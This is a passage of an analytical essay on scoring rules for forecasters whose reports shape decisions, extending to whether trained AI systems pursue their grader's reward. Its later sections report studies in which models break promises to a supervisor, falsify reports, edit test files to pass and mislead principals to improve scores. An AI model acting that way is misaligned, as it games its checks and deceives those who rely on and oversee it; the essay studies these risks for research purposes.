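The principal must also follow the recommendation whatever the prediction is. Suppose the first forecaster mistakenly recommends B, and the second then gives B a 25 percent chance. She would want to reconsider. But if a low forecast can change her decision, the second forecaster can again influence what she tests, which gives it an incentive to mislead her. Dividing the work removes that incentive because it keeps her from using the prediction in the decision.

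Hudson's main reply is that the first forecaster's reward still depends on the principal's utility, which reopens their dispute over how much of her values the principal would have to specify.

Oesterheld points out a clearer advantage of zero-sum scoring, which came out of a discussion with Johannes Treutlein. Shares suit a principal who maximises expected utility, but zero-sum scoring works for almost any consistent ranking of distributions. The hospital director who prefers a lottery between two patients, and whom no single forecaster could serve, can list the lottery as an action. Two forecasters with the same beliefs will describe it honestly if it is the director's preferred option. Oesterheld considers this a minor benefit because he finds expected utility much more plausible than the alternatives.

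## When the forecaster has interests beyond its score

The remedies so far assume that the forecaster prefers one action to another only if that action pays better. Suppose instead that it gains something whenever the principal takes B, whether or not B succeeds. In the running example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, the asymmetric rule pays 0.25 on average for honesty and 0.0625 for the best lie. The forecaster therefore does better by lying if its private gain from B exceeds the difference, 0.1875. Doubling every payment raises this threshold to 0.375.

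No multiple of the score is large enough to prevent lying under every set of beliefs, because a lie lowers the forecaster's expected score less when the two actions are almost equally good. If B's chance of success were 49 percent, a private gain of 0.01 would be enough to make the forecaster lie, though the principal would lose only one percentage point. If she gives the forecaster one full share in her success, it misleads her only when the actions differ by less than its private gain, so she never loses more than that gain. The asymmetric rule protects her less well when success is unlikely. An honest forecaster expects only 0.04 from an action with a 20 percent chance of success, so a private gain of 0.05 is enough for it to divert her to an action with almost no chance.

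### Deducting the private gain

If the principal knows that B is worth 0.3 to the forecaster, she can pay it 0.3 less whenever she takes B. The deduction cancels the private gain, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls such payments *compensation rules* and proves that every proper one is an ordinary proper score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision.

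In one of his examples, a mayor asks a forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance is at least 40 percent, and the forecaster believes the chance is 30 percent and values a booking at 0.05. An honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.21. Reporting 40 percent lowers the expected score to −0.22, but the booking raises the forecaster's total to −0.17. If the mayor deducts 0.05 whenever she rents the hall, the total for reporting 40 percent falls back to −0.22.

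The principal has to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster, and if that depends on the outcome, she has to know it for each outcome. She can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever her decision turns out to be worth to the forecaster, without revealing how she will decide. Keeping the decision rule secret without making the deduction would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it, because the forecaster could still guess the threshold.

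The forecaster may also refuse to take part. After the deduction its expected payment can be negative, and even a positive payment may not be enough if it thinks the mayor would choose the hall without any advice. To prevent this, she must ensure that an honest forecaster's total is at least what its favourite decision would be worth to it. This costs her nothing when their interests agree, but a lot when they conflict strongly. Boutilier therefore advises consulting experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the principal's, or employees whom the principal can require to forecast.

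An error in the mayor's estimate of the forecaster's interests has limited effects. If she knows each value to within δ and always deducts, say, the midpoint of the possible range, the forecaster can gain at most δ by lying. Under the Brier score, a misreport of size *d* lowers its expected score by *d*², so the forecaster never misreports by more than √δ. With δ = 0.01, that is 10 percentage points. The mayor might then rent the hall when the chance of rain is only 31 percent, but the choice matters little to her so close to her threshold. She can reduce the error further with a score that penalises misreports more heavily near the threshold.

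Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the predicted variable and that the principal observes that variable whatever she decides. Rain fits these assumptions. Boutilier's other main example, a division head who forecasts demand for a new product, fits less well, because a company that abandons the product may never learn what demand would have been. When the outcome depends on the action, the principal can still make the deduction, but she has to make it from a score that suits her decision rule. The Brier score minus a deduction works for the mayor, but not for a principal who follows the max rule.

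### Manipulation and bribery on a limited budget

Often the principal doesn't know which experts have an interest in her decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that asks experts how likely an extreme storm is in the next five years and invests in flood defences accordingly. Some experts have ties to construction companies and gain from every dollar the city invests. Others own property that the defences would make less valuable. As in Boutilier's model, the investment doesn't change the chance of a storm.

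They prove that if the city's decision is to depend on the experts' beliefs at all, no payment scheme with a limited budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew those beliefs. A small lie costs an expert almost nothing under a proper score, while its effect on the investment is proportional to its size. Suppose the city consults one expert, invests an extra ℓ dollars times the reported probability, and pays the expert by a Brier score that runs from 0 to β dollars. If the expert earns *C* for each dollar invested, exaggerating by *d* brings it

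$$C\ell d-\beta d^2.$$

The expert gains most by exaggerating its forecast by *Cℓ*/2β, which raises the city's investment by *Cℓ*²/2β. If ℓ is $100 million, β is $10 million and the expert earns one cent per dollar invested (*C* = 0.01), it exaggerates by 5 percentage points and the city overspends by $5 million.

More experts help even if the total budget stays the same. If the city averages the reports of 20 experts and one of them earns the cent per dollar, that expert still exaggerates by 5 points but moves the average by only a quarter of a point, so the city overspends by $250,000. If all 20 have the same interest, it overspends by $5 million again.

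Wüthrich and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally. For decisions that respond linearly to the average report, the worst-case distortion under any scheme is roughly proportional to ℓ² times the experts' total interest, divided by the product of the budget and the number of experts. They also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit for a family of piecewise-linear decisions, by making misreports cost experts the most where the decision is most sensitive to them. If the decision jumps at a threshold, it can be wrong by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the budget and however small the interest. But a principal near her threshold may lose little from such an error.

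Bribes are easier to prevent. Suppose the city plans to invest $30 million plus up to $100 million more, depending on the forecast, and a construction company earns a 5 percent profit on whatever the city invests. In the model, the company bribes an expert by promising it a fraction of the total investment, so it also pays the expert for the first $30 million, which the city would have invested anyway. If accuracy payments are large enough, even the smallest bribe costs the company more than it brings in. With a single expert and the Brier score above, that happens once β exceeds about $8 million. Wüthrich and colleagues' general guarantee is more conservative, requiring a total budget of $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100.

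The guarantee depends on the form of the bribe. A company that knew an expert's honest view and could see its report could pay only for the difference between the two. A small exaggeration costs the expert almost nothing, so the company would always find one worth buying. The city should therefore keep individual reports secret.

Boutilier cites a model by Hanson and Oprea in which market prices become more accurate when a trader with outside interests tries to manipulate them, because the attempt gives other traders a reason to take part.

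### When the forecaster can act on the outcome

So far we have assumed that the forecaster can affect the world only through its report. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward sabotage, and that a market on terrorist attacks may reward terrorism. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that harm the principal, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

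With two outcomes the condition is easy to derive. Once the forecaster has reported *f*, the Brier score pays it

$$-(1-f)^2+f^2=2f-1$$

more for success than for failure. Below 50 percent this is negative, so the forecaster wants the project to fail. Suppose an employee believes that a product launch has an even chance. An honest report has an expected score of −0.25. If the employee reports that the launch is certain to fail and then makes sure that it does, the score is zero, the best possible.

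Removing the motive for sabotage requires the reward for success to be at least as large as the reward for failure, whatever the forecaster reports. For the Brier score, this takes a bonus of at least 1 for success, the same bonus that made it safe with the max rule. The same bonus works because steering the principal to a worse action and sabotaging a good one both lower the chance of success, and the forecaster must not gain from lowering it. Under the asymmetric rule, an employee who reports zero and sabotages the launch earns nothing, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecast. The rule also rewards helpful actions, so an employee who can raise the chance of success from 50 to 70 percent raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.49.

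A forecaster that profits from failure does more damage here. It leads the principal to choose her worst option if it can only report, and if it can also act, it can make every option fail.

With more than two outcomes, a forecaster might be able to exchange a safe result for a gamble. If it can bring about any distribution of outcomes, the principal must again pay it in zero or more shares. Shi and colleagues find that a wider range of rules works when the forecaster's actions are more limited.

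They also show that with *n* forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of *n* times as much as an ordinary one. For example, in a prediction market that uses the Brier score, a trader who lowers the forecast from 80 to 30 percent receives 1 more if the project fails than if it succeeds. To offset this, the organiser has to promise that trader an extra payment of 1 for success, and may have to do the same for every other trader. An ordinary market's total payment doesn't grow with the number of traders.

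The blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* concludes that successful sabotage by human traders is uncommon. It seems to happen only when people can trade with their own money, cause the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. The post mainly recommends ensuring that investigators can obtain trading records. But human traders hold back partly because they fear prosecution, which might not deter an AI system.

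Working slowly is a milder form of sabotage. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker and a manager who forecast how long a task will take. Suppose the forecast is five days and the worker finishes in three. If the penalty is the squared error, the worker is penalized 4 for handing the work in early and nothing for waiting until the fifth day. For tasks of up to ten days, the company can solve this by adding 20 to the penalty for each day the task takes. The total penalty is then 64 for finishing on day three and 100 for waiting. The added penalty depends only on when the task is finished, so the best forecast is still the expected completion time.

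Bacon and colleagues prove that if the manager and the worker both receive a proper score that falls as the task takes longer, they can't gain by colluding, and the worker has no reason to hide information from the manager. It matters that both have this kind of reward, because if the company instead pays the manager for accuracy and the worker for finishing ahead of the forecast, the two can agree on a long forecast and let the work take exactly that long.

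### Paying for research

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes, but the rule doesn't ensure that those beliefs are well informed. Suppose a market study would raise a company's expected profit by $10 million and would cost an adviser $1 million. Giving the adviser 1% of the profit is enough to secure an honest recommendation, but the study would raise the adviser's expected pay by only $100,000, so the adviser skips it.

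The reward's shape also affects which research the forecaster does. The forecaster gains from a study whatever the study adds to the average of *G*, an honest forecaster's expected reward. Suppose the company must choose between two sites, and without research each has a 60 percent chance of success. One study would identify the slightly better site and raise the chance to 63 percent. Another would reveal whether demand will be strong or weak, and so whether the chance is 80 or 40 percent at both sites, which can't affect the choice between them. Under the asymmetric rule, *G* is the square of the chance of success. The useful study raises the average of *G* from 0.36 to about 0.397, and the useless one raises it to 0.40. If the studies cost the same, the forecaster prefers the useless one. A forecaster with a fixed share would gain only from the useful one. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for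 Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite their earlier proof that only fixed shares avoid this problem while still securing honest recommendations.

They then ask how large the shares should be. In their model, each expert can buy one piece of evidence from a private list. The principal doesn't know what evidence is available, what it costs or what an expert has spent. She sees the experts' combined report, takes the action that looks best and pays them according to the predicted and actual results. She measures her utility relative to the best choice she could make without advice. Her *regret* is the gap between her utility after payments and what she could achieve if she controlled the experts and paid only for their research.

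For a single expert, paying half of the principal's gain minimises her worst-case regret. If the study worth $10 million turns out to be free, any payment to the expert is unnecessary, so a half share costs the principal $5 million. If the study costs slightly more than the expert's share, the expert doesn't do it, and the principal loses the gain minus that cost, which is also at most $5 million with a half share. A smaller share would reduce her regret in the first case but increase it in the second. With a tenth, for example, the expert would refuse a study costing $1.1 million, and the principal would lose $8.9 million.

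With *n* experts, each should receive a share of 1/(*n* + 1), and the principal's regret can be as high as *n*/(*n* + 1) of the gain. With nine experts, she keeps a tenth of the gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme, even one that also rewards accurate predictions, guarantees that regret stays within this bound.

The bound is pessimistic because the principal knows so little. If she knows that research is cheap, she can offer less. Suppose she knows that all the experts can get the same evidence at the same price, and that losing any one piece of it either makes no difference or eliminates the whole gain. The best shares for two experts are then 40 and 20 percent, and her regret is at most 60 percent of the gain, compared with 67 percent in the general case. The shares are unequal even though the experts are identical. If a single decisive piece of evidence costs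 31 percent of the gain, the expert with the 40 percent share will buy it, but if each expert had 30 percent, neither would, and she would lose 69 percent.

When there are several experts, the bound applies only if they settle on the equilibrium that is best for the principal. They may instead all do no research because each expects the others to do none. Experts with shares can also lose money if the project does badly, so one that discovers bad news may want to withdraw.

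Other work looks for the scoring rule that most rewards research when the principal's payments are capped. Suppose payments must lie between 0 and 1, the forecaster starts with a belief of 50 percent, and research would move it to 40 or 60. A Brier score that pays 1 minus the squared error rewards this research with an extra 0.01 on average. If the forecaster instead names the more likely outcome and earns 1 when it is right, research earns it an extra 0.1 on average. But that rule works well only if the initial belief is near 50 percent. A forecaster that starts at 70 percent and might move to 60 or 80 would name the same outcome in either case, so research would earn it nothing. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, study a principal who knows only a range of possibilities for what the forecaster might learn, and choose the rule that gives the largest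 reward for research in the worst case. These rules are designed for forecasts that the principal doesn't act on. If the principal does act on them, the conditions on *G* from the earlier sections still apply.

### When a report influences its own grade

All these schemes take the observed outcome as given. But an adviser may submit a long written plan, and the principal may ask a language model to judge how well it worked. If the model reads the plan while judging, a persuasive account of what would count as success can influence the verdict. The model may also have biases that the adviser can exploit, such as the tendency of language models to rate text they wrote themselves more highly.

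In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Nicolas Della Penna compares the actual grading with a reference process that the adviser's report can't influence directly. The *leakage* ε is the most by which the actual process can change the probability of any verdict. The *label sensitivity* *L* is the largest difference that the verdict can make to the payment for a given report. *D* is the most the adviser can gain outside the payment scheme by changing the principal's decision. The *margin* is the least that a dishonest report would cost the adviser under the reference process. Honesty remains the best policy if

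$$\text{margin}>D+2L\varepsilon.$$

In the running example, suppose the adviser recommends A or B, the principal follows the recommendation, and the adviser earns 1 if the judge decides that the action succeeded, so *L* is 1. Recommending B instead of A lowers the true chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, so the margin is 0.25. Suppose also that B is worth an extra 0.1 to the adviser. With a leakage of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.2, which is below the margin, so the adviser still does best by being honest. With a leakage of 0.1, it is 0.3, which is above the margin, and the adviser may lie.

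The factor of two arises because the judge may be too harsh on the honest recommendation and too generous to the dishonest one. In the worst case, a leakage of 0.1 lowers A's recorded chance of success to 0.4 and raises B's to 0.35. The adviser then gives up only 0.05 by recommending B and gains 0.1 outside the scheme. A fixed bias towards B, regardless of the adviser's wording, has the same effect if the adviser knows about it.

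Larger rewards can make up for the outside interest but not for the leakage. If the principal multiplies the payment by *c*, the margin and the label sensitivity both grow by that factor while the outside interest stays at 0.1, so honesty requires *c* × (0.25 − 2ε) > 0.1:

| Leakage | Recorded chance for A, worst case | Recorded chance for B, worst case | Multiplier needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
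| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | More than 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | More than 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | None is enough |

In the last row, B has the better record even though A is the better action. Even an adviser with no outside interest would recommend B, and larger payments would only make that more profitable. Larger payments also fail if the outside interest grows with them, as it does for a vendor whose contract is worth more when the principal has more to spend.

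The margin has to cover even the lie that lowers the forecaster's expected score the least. For a recommendation, that loss comes from naming the wrong action, but a numerical forecast can be exaggerated slightly with almost no loss under a proper score, as the experts on flood defences found. The condition can therefore guarantee complete honesty only when the possible reports differ by more than tiny amounts.

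The principal can reduce the leakage by basing the grade on evidence the adviser doesn't control, such as hidden tests or independent audits. Separate language model calls for the decision and the grade aren't enough if the grading call still includes the adviser's report. If the reference process is too expensive to use every time, she can use it at random. With a leakage of 0.15 and no increase in payments, she would have to use it slightly more than half the time. The adviser must not be able to influence when she uses it, or it would lie only when an audit was unlikely.

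The principal could also compare the advisers with one another, but she has to choose the standard carefully. Suppose several advisers report on the same fact, each is right 70 percent of the time, and she follows the majority. If she pays them all according to the joint decision and the truth, a single report rarely changes the decision. *Beyond Self-Resolution* bounds an adviser's loss from lying at 26 percent of the payment range with five advisers and 3 percent with 21. If she instead pays each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others, the loss from lying approaches 40 percent as the group grows, and no adviser can influence the standard that determines its own payment. This works only while the others are honest, because advisers who agreed in advance on a false answer would all be paid for giving it.

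## Whether a trained AI responds to these incentives

The theorems describe a forecaster that works out which report has the highest expected score and submits it. Training an AI with a scoring rule doesn't guarantee such a forecaster, because training strengthens whatever habits earned high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

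A scoring rule can therefore shape a model without making the model pursue a high score. In the running example, action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. A forecaster that has learned to state how likely things seem will report those figures, even when understating A would earn a higher score. A forecaster that has learned to choose whichever report it expects to score best will behave as the theorems predict. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the process that grades it and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards.

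### Learning from resolved questions

Developers can train a forecaster on questions whose answers they already know, such as whether a company made a profit last year. A forecast can't change these answers, so the usual argument for proper scoring rules holds. Language models get most of their early training this way, from the log score on existing text.

This kind of training never rewards manipulation, but it also can't distinguish the two forecasters just described. When a report doesn't affect the outcome, a forecaster that pursues its score does best by stating its beliefs, so it gives the same forecasts and earns the same reward as one that doesn't pursue its score. Their forecasts may differ only when somebody acts on them.

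A model can sometimes influence which claim the developer tests even when the answer key is fixed. Suppose the developer asks a language model to answer a question and state its confidence that the answer is right, then applies the Brier score to the confidence alone. If the model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, giving that answer with an honest confidence scores −0.24 on average. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, the highest possible score. The model has then chosen the claim whose truth is easiest to predict, as a lone forecaster does when it steers a principal to an action that is sure to fail.

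The same remedy works here. If the developer adds 1 for a right answer, the reward becomes the asymmetric rule, and the expected reward is 0.36 for the model's best answer and 0 for the absurd one.

### Learning from outcomes the forecasts helped to cause

Developers may also want a forecaster to learn from the decisions people make with its help. Whether this teaches manipulation depends on whether each training step accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. As shown earlier, a small change in a performative forecast affects the expected score by changing both the forecast's accuracy and the outcome's predictability. A developer can *block the gradient*, which means computing each training step as if the forecast did not affect the outcome. Training then leaves out the change in predictability and stops only where the forecast is correct.

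Oesterheld and colleagues study several procedures that ignore the forecast's influence in this way, and show that they lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts. One is repeated retraining, in which the developer collects outcomes under the current forecast, fits a new forecast to them and repeats. In the earlier strike example, a forecaster that maximised its score reported 80 percent, though the only correct forecast was 70. Retraining from 80 moves the forecast to 72.5, then 70.6, then 70.2, because each round removes three quarters of the remaining error.

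Another is *no-regret learning*. Regret is the gap between the learner's average score and the score that the best constant forecast would have earned on the same outcomes. If a learner's forecasts settle at *f*, the event happens with some frequency *p*(*f*), and the best constant forecast in hindsight is *p*(*f*). Under the Brier score, the learner's regret is (*f* − *p*(*f*))², so it can fall to zero only if the forecast is correct. Because the comparison holds the outcomes fixed, the learner can't reduce its regret just by making them easier to predict.

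When several forecasts would be correct, the one the model settles on depends on where it starts. In the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all come true. If training takes small steps and the gradient is blocked, a forecast that starts just above 60 percent rises to 90, and one that starts just below falls to 10. The model may therefore end up forecasting a bank run that its own forecast makes likely, even though nobody rewarded it for causing one.

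Retraining never settles when no forecast is correct. For the hospital patient whose risk is 90 percent without extra care and 10 percent with it, full retraining keeps switching the forecast between those two figures. Retraining in small steps keeps the forecast near the hospital's 70 percent cut-off, because each round without care raises it and each round with care lowers it. The downward steps are three times as large as the upward ones, so similar patients go without the extra care about three times in four.

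### An honest mistake that looks like the lie

With a table of conditional forecasts, blocking the gradient removes the reward for steering the principal, but training still doesn't correct forecasts for actions she never takes, a problem unrelated to incentives. Suppose an untrained forecaster starts with 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and the principal always takes the action that looks better. She takes B every time, so training gradually corrects the forecast for B to 0.25 but leaves the forecast for A at 0.2. The final table is the same one that a manipulative forecaster would have submitted.

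If the model had started by overrating A at 0.7, the principal would have taken A, and training would have lowered the forecast to 0.5. Training can correct an overestimate that leads her to take an action because she sees the result, but it can't correct an underestimate that leads her to reject the action. So if she finds that her forecaster is too pessimistic about rejected actions, she can't infer that it has learned to manipulate her.

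Occasional random choices solve this problem more easily than they solve the incentive problem. As the section on random choice showed, if she takes the less promising action one time in ten, a forecaster that pursues the plain Brier score still gains by lying unless she divides the score by the action's probability. Even without that division, a model trained with a blocked gradient learns the right forecast for every action she sometimes takes, however unequal the probabilities, given enough decisions and enough flexibility to fit each row separately.

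### Reinforcement learning has no gradient to block

Many developers now train language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, receives a reward and becomes more likely to produce answers that received above-average rewards. The reward includes the answer's effect on the world, so the model can learn to exploit that effect even though the developer doesn't calculate it.

Suppose a model sometimes submits the honest table and sometimes one that understates A, and the principal acts on whichever she gets. Under the Brier score, the honest tables average −0.25 and the tables that understate A average −0.19. Training on this score makes the tables that understate A more common, even if the model does not represent why they score higher.

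How fast a model learns a behavior in training depends on how often it already shows that behavior. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with success. The paper tests the equation on small language models and on a simpler model with a finite set of actions. In the simpler model, the reward depended on an action's quality, not on the trait itself. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and became less common when the correlation was negative, and the equation tracked these changes closely.

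In the running example, if a fraction *q* of the tables understate A, the covariance between understating A and the reward is 0.0625 × *q*(1 − *q*). This is about 25 times as large when half the tables understate A as when 1% do, and it is zero when none do. A model that never understates A can't learn by trial and error that doing so raises its reward. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends on how the model behaved beforehand. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores this dependence in simplified models where strategies that start out common get further ahead.

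The developer can remove the reward for steering by scoring all the sampled answers on the same decision. A common method called GRPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each sampled table leads to its own simulated decision, the understated tables score higher than the honest ones. They lose that advantage if the principal acts on only one of the tables and the developer scores them all on that decision. The honest and understated tables then score the same when the principal takes B, because they agree about B, and the honest table scores 0.09 more when the principal takes A. Scoring the group on a shared outcome has the same effect as subtracting a rival's score in the zero-sum scheme.

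### Four ways manipulation could return

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if its developers never deliberately run a gradient through that influence.

The first is search, in which a model compares possible reports by their expected scores. A model may do this because developers built it to or because it learned to. Blocking the gradient during training doesn't prevent this, because the comparison takes place when the model answers. Current language models can easily make the comparison in the running example, which is between −0.25 and −0.19. It is less clear whether a model would choose a report because of its score.

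The second is selection between models. Suppose a developer tries two versions on real decisions and keeps the one with the better record. After a hundred decisions like the running example, the version that understates A leads by 0.0625 on average, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. The developer would probably keep it, even though nothing was wrong with any of the training steps. She can avoid this by comparing the versions on the same resolved questions, but customers choosing between rival firms can't easily do that. In the earlier charity example, a firm that steered its clients to the worst project would have a better average score than one that honestly recommended the best, so customers who choose by published accuracy would prefer the worse adviser.

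The third is generalisation. A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it has information that its forecasts have effects. As explained above, its training scores can't rule this out, so finding out requires testing the model itself.

Hudson's last possibility is that developers build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training. This matters mainly because blocking gradients protects against only one kind of learning. A method that compared models by the results of their own advice would have the same fault as selection between versions, while one that used only fixed records would leave the same uncertainty about generalisation.

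### Evidence that models pursue their grader's approval

The risks from search and generalisation both depend on whether trained models respond to what their grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what models believed about their grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards, and trained the model further on them. Putting this information in the model's instructions would have been unreliable, because the model might have recognised the test or disbelieved the claim. The documents left out how AI models behave, so that the model had no described behaviour to imitate.

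The researchers trained two copies of each model on different documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred, for example, double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies should follow the users' preference if the model serves users, and the grader's if it seeks reward. An earlier version of the test failed because it mentioned only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

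To check the method, they trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model appeared to favor the grader slightly, which they attribute to that model's weaker training.

They then applied it to four saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

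A second experiment tested the model's honesty by having it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

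In the first condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the second, that it wanted the task finished. In both conditions, the late version usually did what it thought the grader rewarded. A similar difference appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also examined models that had learned to cheat on programming tests by editing the test files. When the grader's preference conflicted with another party's, a cheating version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

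These results make it hard to assume that a language model will ignore the way its principal rewards it, but they don't establish how it would forecast. The models were trained on documents that stated outright which behaviour the grader rewarded, whereas a forecaster would have to work out from the scoring rule and the decision rule that understating A increases its reward. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested had none of the safety training that a released model would get. The method also assumes that training on the documents changes only the beliefs they describe.

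### Where the habit comes from

A principal will usually consult a general-purpose model, whose response to rewards comes from training on many other tasks. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, describes this training as a selection process in which a pattern of thought spreads if it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. Patterns that were more likely at the start have an advantage. Reasoning about what the grader will reward can raise scores on almost any graded task, while a habit such as running to the right helps only in some. In the mathematical toy model in the essay *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough.

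If that is right, a model trained only to forecast may be less likely to pursue its score than a general assistant later asked for forecasts. The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Developers could use it to find which pressures lead a forecaster to understate how well rejected actions would turn out, before that habit became widespread.

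The habit may also be confined to settings that look like tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but elsewhere behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It also misbehaved on ethical questions when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A principal usually starts the same way, by telling the forecaster how she will score the report. Announcing a reward might therefore do more harm than good if the model is already honest by habit.

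It also matters why a model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim. The first kind matches the forecaster in the theorems, and a well-designed reward gives it reason to be honest. The second has interests beyond its score, so it may accept a lower score when a decision matters enough to it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models are mostly of the first kind.

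### Testing a forecaster whose report decides

Hudson's small networks and Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated markets did learn from decisions that their own forecasts influenced, and learned to manipulate when they had an incentive to. But those systems adjusted directly to their scores and had no information about graders or principals. The o3 experiments tested language models that had such information, but only on coding and honesty tasks.

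The contrastive method could close this gap. An experimenter could train two copies of a language model on documents about how the grader scores conditional forecasts. The first copy's documents would describe a grader that applies the Brier score to whichever action the principal takes, and the second copy's would describe the asymmetric rule. Both copies would then forecast the results of A and B for a principal who takes the better-looking action. A model that reports its beliefs would give A about 0.5 in both copies, while one that maximises its score would put A below 0.25 only in the first. The experimenter could also tell both copies, in a further condition, that a coin toss had already settled the choice. The report would then have no influence on the action, so even a score-maximising forecaster would have no reason to understate A. If the forecast for A stayed low, it would be a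 mistake rather than a response to the incentive.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Developers could try to build a forecaster that has no interest in the consequences of its answers, instead of designing rewards that a self-interested one can't exploit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called the Scientist AI. It is allowed to predict what people will do, how they will deceive one another and what its own answers will cause, but it shouldn't choose its answers to bring about any outcome.

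Their central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that the training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and on the prior, the probabilities that the system starts with. Answers given to users must never produce training updates, and the results of those answers must never influence which later version the developers select. This rules out reinforcement learning on live decisions and the selection between versions described above. Training on resolved questions comes close to meeting the requirement, provided the developers don't choose between models by their records in live use.

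The argument for accuracy begins with the training data. Text from people contains boasts, threats and wishful thinking, and a model that learns to imitate it may pick up the motives behind it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert most sources into records of who said what and when. If a company's press release predicted that a solar project would succeed, the dataset would record only that the company said so. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like would count as facts, and the system would treat other statements about the world as hypotheses.

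Training then moves the predictor towards the *posterior*, the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign after seeing the data. A second component can suggest intermediate hypotheses, and the predictor judges how likely each one is. An answer can be wrong but still honest in their sense if it depends only on the data, the prior and the limits of the model, and not on the effects of giving it.

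The safety argument is about predictors that fit the data well but would cause harm if used. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the odds of specified harms, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. To pass this check, a harmful predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among those that training might produce, and that consequence-invariant training does not favour them. From these assumptions, they prove that the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is small.

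One objection is that a system able to predict schemers might become a schemer itself. The proposal's answer is that the system treats expressions of goals as evidence to explain, so it has no reason to adopt them. Another objection is that a system without goals would be of little use. The answer here is that separate, inspectable software can do any planning needed, and the predictor can check the plans. The proposal specifies what the conversion of sources must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it assumes that nobody has selected the data to mislead. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power.

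The main question is whether coordinated errors really are rare. If harm required 20 independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, the probability would be one in 10²⁰. But a single motive can produce all 20 at once, and the probability then depends on how likely training is to produce that motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a single goal that applies everywhere is simple in a way that training might favour. The reward-seeking in o3 is some evidence for this, but it grew during a kind of reinforcement learning that Bengio and colleagues would avoid. The o3 evidence gives developers a reason to try Bengio and colleagues' approach, but it doesn't show whether that approach would work.

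### What would remain of the principal's problem

If developers could build a disinterested predictor, the principal wouldn't need to match a scoring rule to her decision rule or reveal her values. She could ask for a forecast for each action, then apply a hurdle, consult a committee or change her mind, without giving the predictor a reason to mislead her.

She would still have to ask the right question, because forecasts that affect their own outcomes, coarsely described actions and hidden causes create problems whatever the forecaster's motives.

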